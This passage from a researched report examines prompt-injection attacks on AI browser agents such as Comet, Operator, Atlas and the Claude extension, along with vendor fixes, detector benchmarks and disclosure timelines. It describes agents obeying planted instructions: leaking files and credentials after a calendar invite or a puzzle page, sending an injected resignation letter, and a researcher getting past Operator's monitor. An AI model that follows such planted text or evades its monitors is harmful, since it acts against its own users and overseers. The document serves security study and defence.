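In a statement to SecurityWeek, Perplexity called SquareX's work "fake security research" and argued that the video showed a person, not an agent, installing malware. It also denied that Comet ran local commands without consent, saying that users set up such connections themselves and confirm each further command. SquareX replied that it had never accused the agent of installing the extension, and had used the extension only to demonstrate the interface without attacking Perplexity. It also said that its tests had produced no permission request, as SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reported.

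Both statements about consent could be accurate, because Perplexity described what happens when a user sets up a local tool, while SquareX described calls from an extension that came with the browser. SquareX said three outside researchers had reproduced its attack, but the press accounts do not name them.

The companies also disagree about how SquareX reported its findings. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and had received no reply when it published them on 19 November. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told TechRadar that SquareX had sent only a link to a Google document that the company couldn't open, and had not answered Perplexity's request for access. TechRadar covered the exchange in *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*.

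After publication, Perplexity updated Comet without announcing it. SquareX noticed that its demonstration now produced a message that the local interface was not enabled. Perplexity acknowledged the change and said it had acted out of an "abundance of caution". Its spokesperson said the publicity might inspire others to try new attacks.

The update confirms that the interface existed and that Perplexity could switch it off remotely. It does not prove that SquareX was right about the risk, since the attack had demanding preconditions and a cautious company might disable a rarely used feature anyway. Disabling the interface was a more complete repair than any Perplexity had made to Comet's handling of page text, because rewording an attack achieves nothing while the interface is off. Perplexity published no notice, so users could not tell whether the change was permanent. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's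 head of security research, expressed hope that the company would not turn the interface back on without telling users.

### A boundary around local files

The best documented fix began on 22 October 2025, when Zenity Labs reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker. Perplexity's security team called prompt injection unsolved the same day. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* calls the attack "zero-click", although the user had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. In one run, Comet displayed a warning only after it had sent the data, and in another it displayed none.

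| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the attack |
| 21 November 2025 | Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, raises the report to its top severity level |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix and asks Zenity Labs to check it |
| 27 January 2026 | Zenity Labs confirms that the original attack fails, but finds a way around the fix |
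| 11 February 2026 | Perplexity issues a second patch |
| 13 February 2026 | Zenity Labs confirms that the second patch works |
| 3 March 2026 | Zenity publishes its findings |

In January, Zenity Labs researchers found that Comet's agent could again browse the computer's folders if they wrote a local file's address in a different way. Had they repeated only the original attack, the fix would have appeared to work. A repair that covered both forms of the address came 112 days after the first report.

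Perplexity's completed fix uses code to block Comet's agent from opening local file addresses, whatever the model decides. Users can still open those files themselves. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs calls the block a "hard boundary" and the confirmation a "soft" one, since the model still decides when to ask for confirmation.

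The evidence for the second patch is stronger than for any of Perplexity's other fixes. Zenity's researchers, who had found the attack and then bypassed the first patch, tested the second one and said publicly that it worked. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it had no commercial reason to make Comet look safer than it was.

The block applies only to local files. Zenity (2026) announced the finding as part of PleaseFix, a family of vulnerabilities in several agentic browsers, and described a second route through the password manager 1Password. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reported that if the user had already signed in to 1Password, Comet could change settings and passwords or extract secrets. It also reported that Perplexity had issued a fix in February, without distinguishing between the two routes. Zenity Labs' timeline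 covers the file theft. A rule about file addresses would not stop an agent from opening a password manager, so there is much less public evidence that the 1Password route was fixed.

Zenity Labs attributes the attack to Comet merging the user's request with instructions from outside content into one plan. After February, an invitation might still have misled the agent, but it could no longer lead the agent to the user's files.

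### How well BrowseSafe detects attacks

Perplexity's general defence against prompt injection has several layers. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, summed up the company's philosophy as "Strong security should not necessitate major degradations in user experience." Zhang and colleagues describe a design in which Comet's makers treat whatever the agent's tools return as untrusted and clean up the raw page. A detector then scans the content, and the system intervenes if the detector finds an attack. According to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*, Perplexity described the detector, also named BrowseSafe, as "one layer in a broader defence approach", alongside limited tool permissions and user confirmation.

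BrowseSafe is a model that reads a page's HTML, the code behind the page, and classifies it as safe or malicious. Perplexity released it for anyone to use, along with 14,719 sample pages. The team trained the detector on 11,039 of these pages and tested it on the other 3,680. Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench* gives the test results:

- **Precision** was 97.8%, which is the share of flagged pages that really contained an attack.
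- **Recall** was 84.1%, which is the share of attacks that the detector flagged.
- **The F1 score**, which combines the two, was 90.4%.

The detector therefore missed about 16% of the attacks in Perplexity's own test. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gave a higher "detection rate of 91 percent", which matches the average of the detector's accuracy on malicious and on harmless pages in Perplexity's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, caught slightly more attacks (85.5%) but raised many more false alarms. BrowseSafe was faster and had higher precision, but it also had the advantage of being trained on pages produced by the same process as the test pages.

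In its launch post, Perplexity went further than "one layer" and said that developers could "immediately harden their systems" without building their own protections from scratch. Lasso, another company that sells AI security, tested this claim in December 2025. Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) reported in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* that the detector marked 36% of their malicious inputs as safe.

Lasso tested the detector without an agent, so 36% is not an attack success rate for Comet. The figure also depends on how Lasso disguised its attacks. Oxenberg explained the gap between the two tests in TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026). He said internal benchmarks usually measure whether a model detects attacks that its makers already know, while attackers look for the assumptions behind the model.

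The detector missed 16% of the attacks in its makers' test, 36% in Lasso's and about half in a study of leaks between websites by researchers at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley. The three tests used different attacks, so the rates are not directly comparable. But higher miss rates in the outside tests are what one would expect if the detector had learned the style of its training examples better than what makes something an attack.

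### What Perplexity's researchers found in 2026

Perplexity's researchers have since tested this problem themselves, with colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) replaced most of the invented attacks with real ones. The researchers started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three AI models then judged whether each suspicious page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and all three agreed that 58,036 pages did. Planted instructions therefore do appear on the web, but the count doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers examined only pages that had already raised suspicion.

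The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. After allowing for duplicates, the later check confirmed at most about 11% of those flags, even if every confirmed attack came from a flagged page. An agent that refused every flagged page would therefore have blocked many harmless ones.

The team trained new detectors on its collection. When the detector read a page's HTML, it missed about 2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. When it read the simplified page outline that many agents use instead, it missed about 8% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. These results are much better than the 2025 figures, though the training and test pages again came from one collection. Even at the lowest false alarm rate, if one page in a thousand carried an attack, the detector would flag about 14 harmless pages for each attack it caught.

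A separate detector for screenshots missed about 7% of attacks. It covers the kind of image that Brave had used against Comet a year earlier. The original BrowseSafe could not read such images because it worked on HTML.

Models could still follow attacks that they were able to recognise. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. A product benefits from such a model's ability to detect attacks only if it runs detection as a separate check and acts on the result.

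The most relevant experiment for judging fixes compared unchanged attacks with adapted ones. The researchers ran seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. The planted instructions, exactly as found on the web, succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. An automated adaptive attacker then revised each instruction that failed, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

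Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than those that only had to alter the agent's answer (8% versus 41% against Sonnet 5). The researchers tested models in a closed environment, not Comet with all its layers, so these rates don't apply to the browser. The results do show how misleading it can be to test a model by replaying the original attacks, since GPT-5.5 resisted more than 99% of those but fell to variants of them in about two-thirds of tasks.

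### Which fixes the record supports

The public evidence for each of Comet's reported flaws varies accordingly.

| Flaw and date of report or test | Did the demonstrated attack stop working? | Did variants stop working? | Is the cause gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail theft in the audit, April 2025 | Yes, according to Perplexity | No: a similar attack worked in July | No |
| Hidden Reddit comment, July 2025 | Apparently, in the finder's test of 13 August | No, according to the finder's later note | No |
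| Malicious link, August 2025 | No fix announced | No evidence | No evidence |
| False upgrade notice, September 2025 | Repairs under way in October; no confirmation | No evidence | No evidence |
| Faint text in screenshots, October 2025 | No fix recorded | No evidence | No |
| File theft by calendar invitation, October 2025 | Yes, in January 2026 | The known one did, in February 2026 | The agent can't open local files, but outside text can still mislead it |
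| Hidden command interface, November 2025 | Yes, according to both sides | Yes, while the interface stays off | Switched off, not shown to be removed |

The record shows only that Perplexity's fixes for prompt injection stopped particular attacks, a limit the company's 2025 statements did not make clear. A customer who read that the vulnerability was fixed, or later that the company had closed the gaps before launch, could reasonably have concluded that a web page could no longer make Comet act against its user. By October 2025, Perplexity's own security team was saying otherwise. In the same academics' tests in mid-2026, after these repairs, planted instructions still made Comet disclose private data in most runs.

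The two repairs that went further both removed capabilities from the agent. Perplexity could block access to local files and switch off the command interface because most customers would hardly notice. It can't remove email access in the same way, because reading and sending messages is part of what it advertises. The data that the auditors and Brave took came from Gmail.

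## Claims of staying ahead of attackers: OpenAI's agents

Perplexity announced fixes after outsiders found flaws in Comet. OpenAI claimed more boldly that it was finding attacks on its browser agent first. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025), OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas and said it was "discovering novel attack strategies internally before they show up in the wild". It also said that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

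The two statements are compatible, since a company could keep finding new attacks early without ever running out of them. Being ahead of attackers could mean, among other things, that OpenAI finds each kind of attack before criminals use it on customers. To confirm this, outsiders would need a dated record of OpenAI's discoveries and of criminals' first attempts. It is also easy to find attacks first while few criminals are trying.

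OpenAI may also mean that it is ahead of outside researchers. It wrote that its automated testing had produced attack strategies that neither its human testers nor any external report had described. Outsiders can partly check this, because researchers usually publish what they found and when they found it.

OpenAI wrote that it was optimistic its approach could "materially reduce real-world risk". If it did, attacks should succeed less often on the same test after the update, but the post gives no success rate from before or after.

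### Operator's record

OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, came with a monitor, a separate model that inspected the screen and paused the task if it detected a possible planted instruction. OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts that its own testers had already made in red-teaming sessions. The monitor missed only one, which Operator did not follow. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

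Johann Rehberger, who later found the upload gap in Claude's sandbox, paid $200 for a month of Operator and got past the monitor. *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that began with a GitHub issue, a public bug report that strangers can usually post. The attack made Operator disclose private profile details from sites where the user was logged in, including an email address from Hacker News and a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

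Confirmation requests failed too. Operator usually asked for approval before it submitted a form, but Willison (2025), in a post also titled *ChatGPT Operator*, noted that this protection did not cover every way typed text can leave a page. Confirmation requests nearly always stopped Rehberger when he tried to make Operator change account settings, though one such attack worked, only on his first attempt.

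Rehberger sent the findings to OpenAI about three weeks before Willison linked to them on 17 February 2025, so he had bypassed the monitor within about a week of Operator's launch. His demonstrations worked fairly reliably for another two weeks and then stopped working. He could not tell what OpenAI had changed, and expected that other ways around the defences remained.

Some of Rehberger's early attempts had set off the monitor. When he returned a few days later with refined versions, they often worked, and he concluded that the monitor had not yet been updated to catch his attack. OpenAI had improved the monitor in a day when its own testers reported new attacks. Rehberger's experience is only one case, but it suggests that OpenAI responded more slowly to attacks on the live product.

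In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a version of its o3 model. OpenAI (2025) reported that attacks succeeded in 20% of its fixed scenarios, down from 23%. The original test had 31 scenarios, so that is a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI kept the same monitor, which it called the primary layer of defence.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July for the product that absorbed Operator, allows a better comparison because it gives the share of attacks each model resisted when using a visual browser. The table converts those figures to attack success rates.

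| Attack | Operator, original model | Operator, o3 model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, from red-teaming scenarios | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 42% | 25% | 33% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but it was worse than its immediate predecessor at resisting both kinds of theft. A third of attacks succeeded in the last test, which covers the kind of theft Rehberger had demonstrated. OpenAI tested the models without monitors or confirmations, so attacks succeeded less often against customers.

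### Atlas's first week

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, and outsiders demonstrated attacks within days. In one, buttons on a web page could cause the agent to replace the user's clipboard with a malicious link without detecting it. A user who later pasted the link might land on a phishing site. When Nolan asked OpenAI for comment on Atlas's risks, the company referred her to the launch statement by its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who had called prompt injection unsolved.

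On 28 October, a week after launch, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes that the agent would use a clipboard separate from the user's. OpenAI did not link the change to the demonstration, but a separate clipboard blocks that attack even if a page misleads the model.

Futurism's *Barred Out* reported another demonstration, in which text in a Google Docs document made Atlas print a short slogan instead of the summary the user had asked for. The researcher took no data. The result shows only that Atlas could still follow instructions in a document after the training Stuckey had described, and his statement had allowed for that.

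The third finding concerned the address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to the agent. On 24 October, *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) reported that Atlas could mistake text disguised as a web address for a command from the user. The victim would first have to paste the text into the bar. According to TechSpot, an attacker could use this to open phishing pages or delete the user's files from Google Drive. Jordà wrote the report for NeuralTrust, which sells AI security. The company recommended checking addresses more strictly and asking users whether they meant to visit a site or instruct the agent.

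Three days later LayerX described a flaw in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. LayerX found that an attacker could use the victim's existing login to add malicious instructions to those notes. ChatGPT might then act on the instructions during a later, unrelated task. The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, but LayerX considered Atlas users especially exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details.

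OpenAI's release notes for Atlas up to 10 March 2026 mention neither the address-bar flaw nor the memory flaw. OpenAI may still have fixed them. Several entries say only "Bug fixes", and OpenAI could have repaired ChatGPT's memory without changing the browser.

OpenAI had said at launch that the Atlas agent could not read or write ChatGPT's memories. LayerX's finding does not contradict this, because the attack used the victim's login, not the agent. But a customer could easily have taken the assurance to mean that a web page could not tamper with those memories.

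### How OpenAI's automated attacker works

The December update came out of a system that OpenAI built to attack its own agent. It works in five steps:

1. OpenAI gives a language model a harmful goal, such as making the browser agent send an email or a bank payment. The model writes text to plant in something the agent will read.
2. The attacking model sends a draft to a simulator, which works out how the agent would behave if it came across the text.
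3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise its draft, and may repeat this several times before it commits to a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the strategies that led to success and weakens those that failed.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent to ignore the attacks that worked. It also uses the records to improve monitors, the agent's written instructions and other safeguards.

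Reinforcement learning suits this job because an attack on an agent may take many steps, and nobody knows whether it has worked until the end. OpenAI reported that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In the published example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained model before publishing the post.

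The third step gives OpenAI an advantage because its attacker can see which part of the text the agent considered and why the agent refused. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so a researcher whose attack fails may not learn how close it came to working. OpenAI can also pay for far more attempts than most researchers can. The system therefore plausibly finds attacks that no outsider has reported.

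OpenAI's attacker may not find most of the attacks that outsiders could. OpenAI wrote that some of the attacker's strategies were new to its human testers, but didn't say how many of the testers' strategies the attacker had also found. Retraining may also protect OpenAI's agents mainly against attacks that resemble the ones used in training, a weakness that Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards had.

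The address-bar flaw NeuralTrust found shows another limit. OpenAI's attacker looks for text that misleads the agent, but here the browser presented an outsider's text as the user's own request. Training the model doesn't fix this kind of flaw, just as it doesn't fix the forged commands to the Claude extension.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan (2025) reported a broader objection in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido Security, argued that automated testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". He thought Atlas needed much clearer limits on what the agent may do and whose instructions it should follow.

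Two later academic tests support the sceptics. The University of Washington researchers' simple instruction worked on Atlas within about six weeks of the announcement. In the June 2026 study of leaks between websites, attacks written in advance succeeded in most runs. Neither team had run the same test before December, so Atlas may still have improved. But OpenAI had not blocked these attacks before researchers tried them, and in that sense it was not ahead of them.

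### From staying ahead to limiting the damage

Techlicious noted that OpenAI "hasn't shared" whether its security updates had reduced the chances of a successful real-world attack. The closest evidence is that planted attacks succeeded about a quarter less often against GPT-6 Sol than against GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI kept its test the same. But that test covers models reading many kinds of content, not Atlas or the experience of actual users.

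In 2026 OpenAI put more emphasis on what happens after an attack succeeds. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), the company wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a con artist tells a plausible story. Filters that sort content into safe and malicious usually miss these attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

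OpenAI's example was an email it had learned of from outside researchers, who reported it in 2025, rather than from its own attacker. The email looked like ordinary office correspondence and tried to make ChatGPT send an employee's details to an outsider. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the employer caps the refunds. ChatGPT's equivalent of the cap is a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in data about to be sent to a third party. If it finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. In Atlas, the check applied to navigation and bookmarks. OpenAI doesn't say in its post how often the check misses a leak.

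The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had given similar advice in December 2025. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, it warned that developers might never fully prevent prompt injection and told organisations to focus on reducing its risk and impact.

Lockdown Mode is the strictest of OpenAI's limits on the damage an attack can do. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for businesses, schools and healthcare organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker. This removes one of the three conditions for data theft, a way to send the data out, though a hostile page could still mislead the model.

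Lockdown Mode also turns off Agent Mode. OpenAI wrote that it disables some features entirely because it can't give strong guarantees about the safety of data in them. Customers who want OpenAI's strongest protection against prompt injection have to give up the browser agent. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users.

For everyone else, OpenAI attached "Elevated Risk" labels to certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant Codex. It promised to remove a label once security had improved enough for general use. Removal would give customers a public sign of progress, but OpenAI decides when to do it and has set no attack success rate as a threshold. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* states that the industry's safeguards have not yet "fully addressed" the risks.

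OpenAI discontinued Atlas before it could show whether the December approach would work there over the long term. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date the browser would stop working, about a month after the planned announcement. James Sun of OpenAI said the company ended Atlas because people were reluctant to change browsers and building one did not suit its strengths, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. He did not cite security, so the closure is not evidence that the defences had failed.

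The Atlas agent's work moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI says the app supports agentic work that includes downloads and logging in to accounts. When Atlas launched, OpenAI listed the agent's inability to download files among its safety limits. Findings about Atlas, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the products that replaced it.

### Planted instructions on the live web

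Whether OpenAI is ahead of criminals also depends on what criminals are doing. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched for planted instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many came from harmless pages, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches in groups and inspected unclear cases by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts.

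| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI's task, for unclear reasons | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtaining secret information | 13 | 10 |

Most of the instructions came from website owners, many of whom were trying to keep AI companies from copying their content. Only 13 sought secret information, and nine of those asked for the AI system's own hidden instructions. A total of 157 tried to trigger commands, some of them destructive. Some instructions had more than one purpose.

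The team rarely found the kind of attack that Brave demonstrated on Comet, in which a stranger plants instructions in a comment on someone else's site. In Common Crawl, 127 pages had instructions planted in comments or other user contributions, about one page in ten million. About half of the instructions in the study were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. A browser agent that works from screenshots or the page's text would not normally see them.

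Most of the planted instructions also failed. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing the instructions. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. Perplexity's researchers found that attacks copied unchanged from the web seldom worked, although adapted versions often did.

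On this evidence, OpenAI was probably ahead of the people planting instructions on public web pages in late 2025, but mainly because most of them were not trying to steal from anyone and used crude methods. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the instructions.

The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed more skilful attacks. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks read like ordinary messages. The search also covered only the public pages in Common Crawl, which does not include emails, calendar invitations or shared documents. Those carried many of the attacks researchers have demonstrated.

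OpenAI can see more of this activity. In March 2026 it wrote that attackers most often try to make ChatGPT send secret information from a conversation to an outsider, but on the public web such attempts were the rarest kind. It said most of the attacks it knew of failed because the model refused, but did not say how many were attempted or succeeded.

### Why few known victims is weak evidence of safety

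The findings about Operator and Atlas are demonstrations and do not report thefts from customers. The Hacker News found no sign that criminals had used the BragJack attacks or the leak from ChatGPT's code sandbox. If stealing from users of browser agents were as easy as the demonstrations suggest, one might expect to hear of more victims.

But a victim may never learn of the theft. The agent works in the user's own accounts, so an email it forwards for an attacker can look like one the user sent. A user who discovers a stolen password may blame an ordinary phishing message or a breach at another company. If attackers robbed 1,000 users, and one in ten noticed, one in ten of those traced the theft to the agent, and one in ten of those cases became public, the public would hear of one victim.

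The small number of known victims is evidence that attackers aren't making agents delete mailboxes or send resignation letters on a large scale, because many users would notice and complain. It is much weaker evidence against quiet data theft, which most of the researchers demonstrated.

Criminals may also have had little reason to attack Atlas, which ran only on Macs and offered agent mode only to paying customers. Ordinary phishing could reach far more people. Their incentives may change now that OpenAI offers its agent through Chrome, so Atlas's quiet first year is a poor guide to the risk its successors face.

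## How vendors handle outside reports

Outside researchers who successfully attacked Atlas, Comet and Claude usually told the vendor before they told the public. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it, commonly about 90 days. The delay gives the vendor a head start on criminals, and the prospect of publication pushes it to fix the flaw in that time.

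### Why prompt injection fits the practice poorly

Coordinated disclosure developed around ordinary software flaws, and it can work well for them, as it did with ShadowPrompt. Anthropic had patched the Claude extension before Koi published its findings, so Koi could tell users to check that they had version 1.0.41 or later.

Prompt injection is harder to reproduce because the same planted text may work on one run and fail on the next. If an attack succeeds one time in ten and attempts are independent, an engineer who tries it five times will see nothing wrong 59% of the time, and may close the report. After a fix, the researcher who reported the attack needs 29 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is now below 10%.

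There may also be no faulty code to fix. In the conference abstract *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026), a co-founder of the security company Zenity, lists the broad powers that vendors have given their agents and says, "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities." An agent that can read every site its user can read is working as intended, so a vendor can accept everything in a report and still decline to change the product. Bargury later announces "a new vulnerability class" in the same abstract. Both descriptions are fair, because vendors deliberately gave agents this access without intending them to use it for strangers.

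Vendors seldom issue CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, for prompt injection. A company's IT staff can use a CVE number to look up a flaw and check whether their version has it. This works badly for a model that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can change the model without issuing a new version number. Even some ordinary software flaws, including three of the BragJack findings, have no CVE number. People who find flaws without CVE numbers have given them names instead.

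### BioShocking: one attack on six products

LayerX gave the name BioShocking to an attack that began with a web page containing a puzzle. The page led agents to act as if they were playing a game in which normal rules didn't apply, and the models' training to refuse harmful actions failed to prevent this. LayerX reported that Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension and three smaller browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) copied login credentials from the user's GitHub repository and handed them over. The credentials were in a harmless text file that the firm had prepared for the test.

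LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025 and to OpenAI and the three smaller companies on 30 October, but not to Anthropic until 26 January 2026. The attack was public by 24 June, when *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described it. LayerX lists OpenAI's status as "Fixed", Perplexity's as "Closed / ignored" and Anthropic's as "Patch failed". The three smaller companies never responded.

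LayerX, which reported the problem, is the only source for these outcomes. Mascellino contacted the vendors but quoted no reply. LayerX gives no date for OpenAI's fix or Anthropic's failed patch, and doesn't say how many attempts each product took. "Fixed" might mean only that this puzzle stopped working on Atlas. It might also mean that OpenAI made the agent ask before copying anything from a logged-in account, as LayerX recommends, which would protect users against other cover stories too.

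"Closed / ignored" is just as unclear, since it could mean that an engineer studied the report and disagreed or that nobody read it. Perplexity had already dismissed an earlier LayerX report, on CometJacking, in 2025. A spokesperson then told TIME that the report had been poorly worded.

A researcher who finds an attack that works on many products has no good time to publish it. Publishing as soon as one vendor has a fix exposes the other vendors' customers, but waiting for every vendor lets a company that never answers delay the warning indefinitely. LayerX waited about eight months after most of its reports. By its own count, only one of the six products had a working fix by then. In the meantime, users had no warning that might have led them to keep their agents logged out of GitHub.

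### Seven vendors, one academic report

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, gave seven vendors more than 60 days' notice of their findings. Their report mainly concerned what agents could reach across websites, and it included a simplified attack on Atlas. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report and gave "thoughtful responses." OpenAI declined it because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection.

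The published accounts differ on the other three vendors. In their FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner list Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that had not replied, and leave Perplexity out. In the paper, they list Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied. The University of Washington later reported that Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded and that Perplexity and OpenAI had declined. The most likely explanation is that Perplexity declined after the researchers finished the paper, and that the first "Firefox" in the FAQ should be "Perplexity".

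Mozilla probably never answered, but it also had the least to fix because Firefox gave the AI the fewest powers. Anthropic's silence is more troubling because the researchers singled out Claude for Chrome as a product to be careful with. Either company could still have acted on the report without replying to it.

OpenAI had some grounds for its answer. A vendor that receives many speculative reports needs a way to sort them, and a working attack is strong evidence that a problem is real. The Washington instruction was crude, and in one test the user asked the agent to do whatever the page said, so that test hardly counted as an attack.

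However, the report was mainly about the missing boundary between sites. OpenAI expects some injections to succeed, so it has good reason to care what a successful one can reach. OpenAI's requirement also pushes academics to build more dangerous attacks than they need to make their point, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner had deliberately avoided developing sophisticated injections. Less than two months after they presented their work, Wang and colleagues published attacks that made Atlas leak data between sites.

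OpenAI's decisions on the two reports were consistent. It fixed BioShocking, whose report demonstrated a complete theft, and declined the Washington report, which in its view did not demonstrate one. Perplexity declined both reports. Anthropic tried to fix BioShocking and did not respond to the Washington researchers.

### How long the main disclosures took

The numbers in brackets are days since the finder's report.

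| Finding | Reported | First recorded answer | Fix | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Reddit comment, Comet (Brave) | 25 July 2025 | 27 July (2) | 27 July (2), incomplete; apparent fix by 13 August (19), later disputed | 20 August (26) |
| False upgrade notice, Comet (ActiveFence) | 16 September 2025 | 25 September (9), "non-applicable" | None confirmed | 6 October (20) |
| File theft by calendar invitation, Comet (Zenity Labs) | 22 October 2025 | 4 December (43) | 23 January 2026 (93), bypassed; 11 February (112) | 3 March 2026 (132) |
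| Hidden command interface, Comet (SquareX) | 4 November 2025 | Disputed | Switched off after publication | 19 November (15) |
| ShadowPrompt, Claude extension (Koi) | 26 December 2025 | 27 December (1) | 15 January 2026 (20) | 26 March 2026 (90) |
| BioShocking, Comet (LayerX) | 20 October 2025 | Closed, no date | None | By 24 June 2026 (247) |
| BioShocking, Atlas | 30 October 2025 | No date | Fixed, no date | By 24 June 2026 (237) |
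| BioShocking, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | 30 October 2025 | None | None | By 24 June 2026 (237) |
| BioShocking, Claude extension | 26 January 2026 | No date | Failed, no date | By 24 June 2026 (149) |

The handling of ShadowPrompt comes closest to a model case. Anthropic confirmed the vulnerability in a day and patched it in 20, and SOCRadar dates the first press coverage to the ninetieth day. But Arkose Labs' CAPTCHA component also needed a fix. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January and reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed. Koi told Arkose Labs on 3 February, 39 days after telling Anthropic, and Arkose Labs fixed the component in 16 days. Anyone who hadn't updated the extension therefore waited 55 days for a fix instead of 20.

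Another company can sometimes protect users before the agent's maker does. After Zenity Labs used Perplexity's Comet browser to reach the password manager 1Password, 1Password published an advisory and added stricter settings in late January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. Perplexity released its second patch in February.

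Quick patches aren't always effective. Perplexity's first repair of the flaw Brave reported took two days and was incomplete. Anthropic patched the ClaudeBleed flaw in its extension on 6 May 2026, and AI Central reported that LayerX got around the patch within three hours. Perplexity took 112 days to block access to local files, the longest repair with full dates in the table, but that fix is also one of the best confirmed.

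The table covers only six findings, far too few to rank vendors, and the finders chose which cases to publish and supplied most of the dates. If a vendor handles 90 of 100 reports well, the ten failures make better stories and so are more likely to become public, which may make the vendor look careless. The opposite bias is also possible, since a researcher whose report was dismissed may give up and publish nothing.

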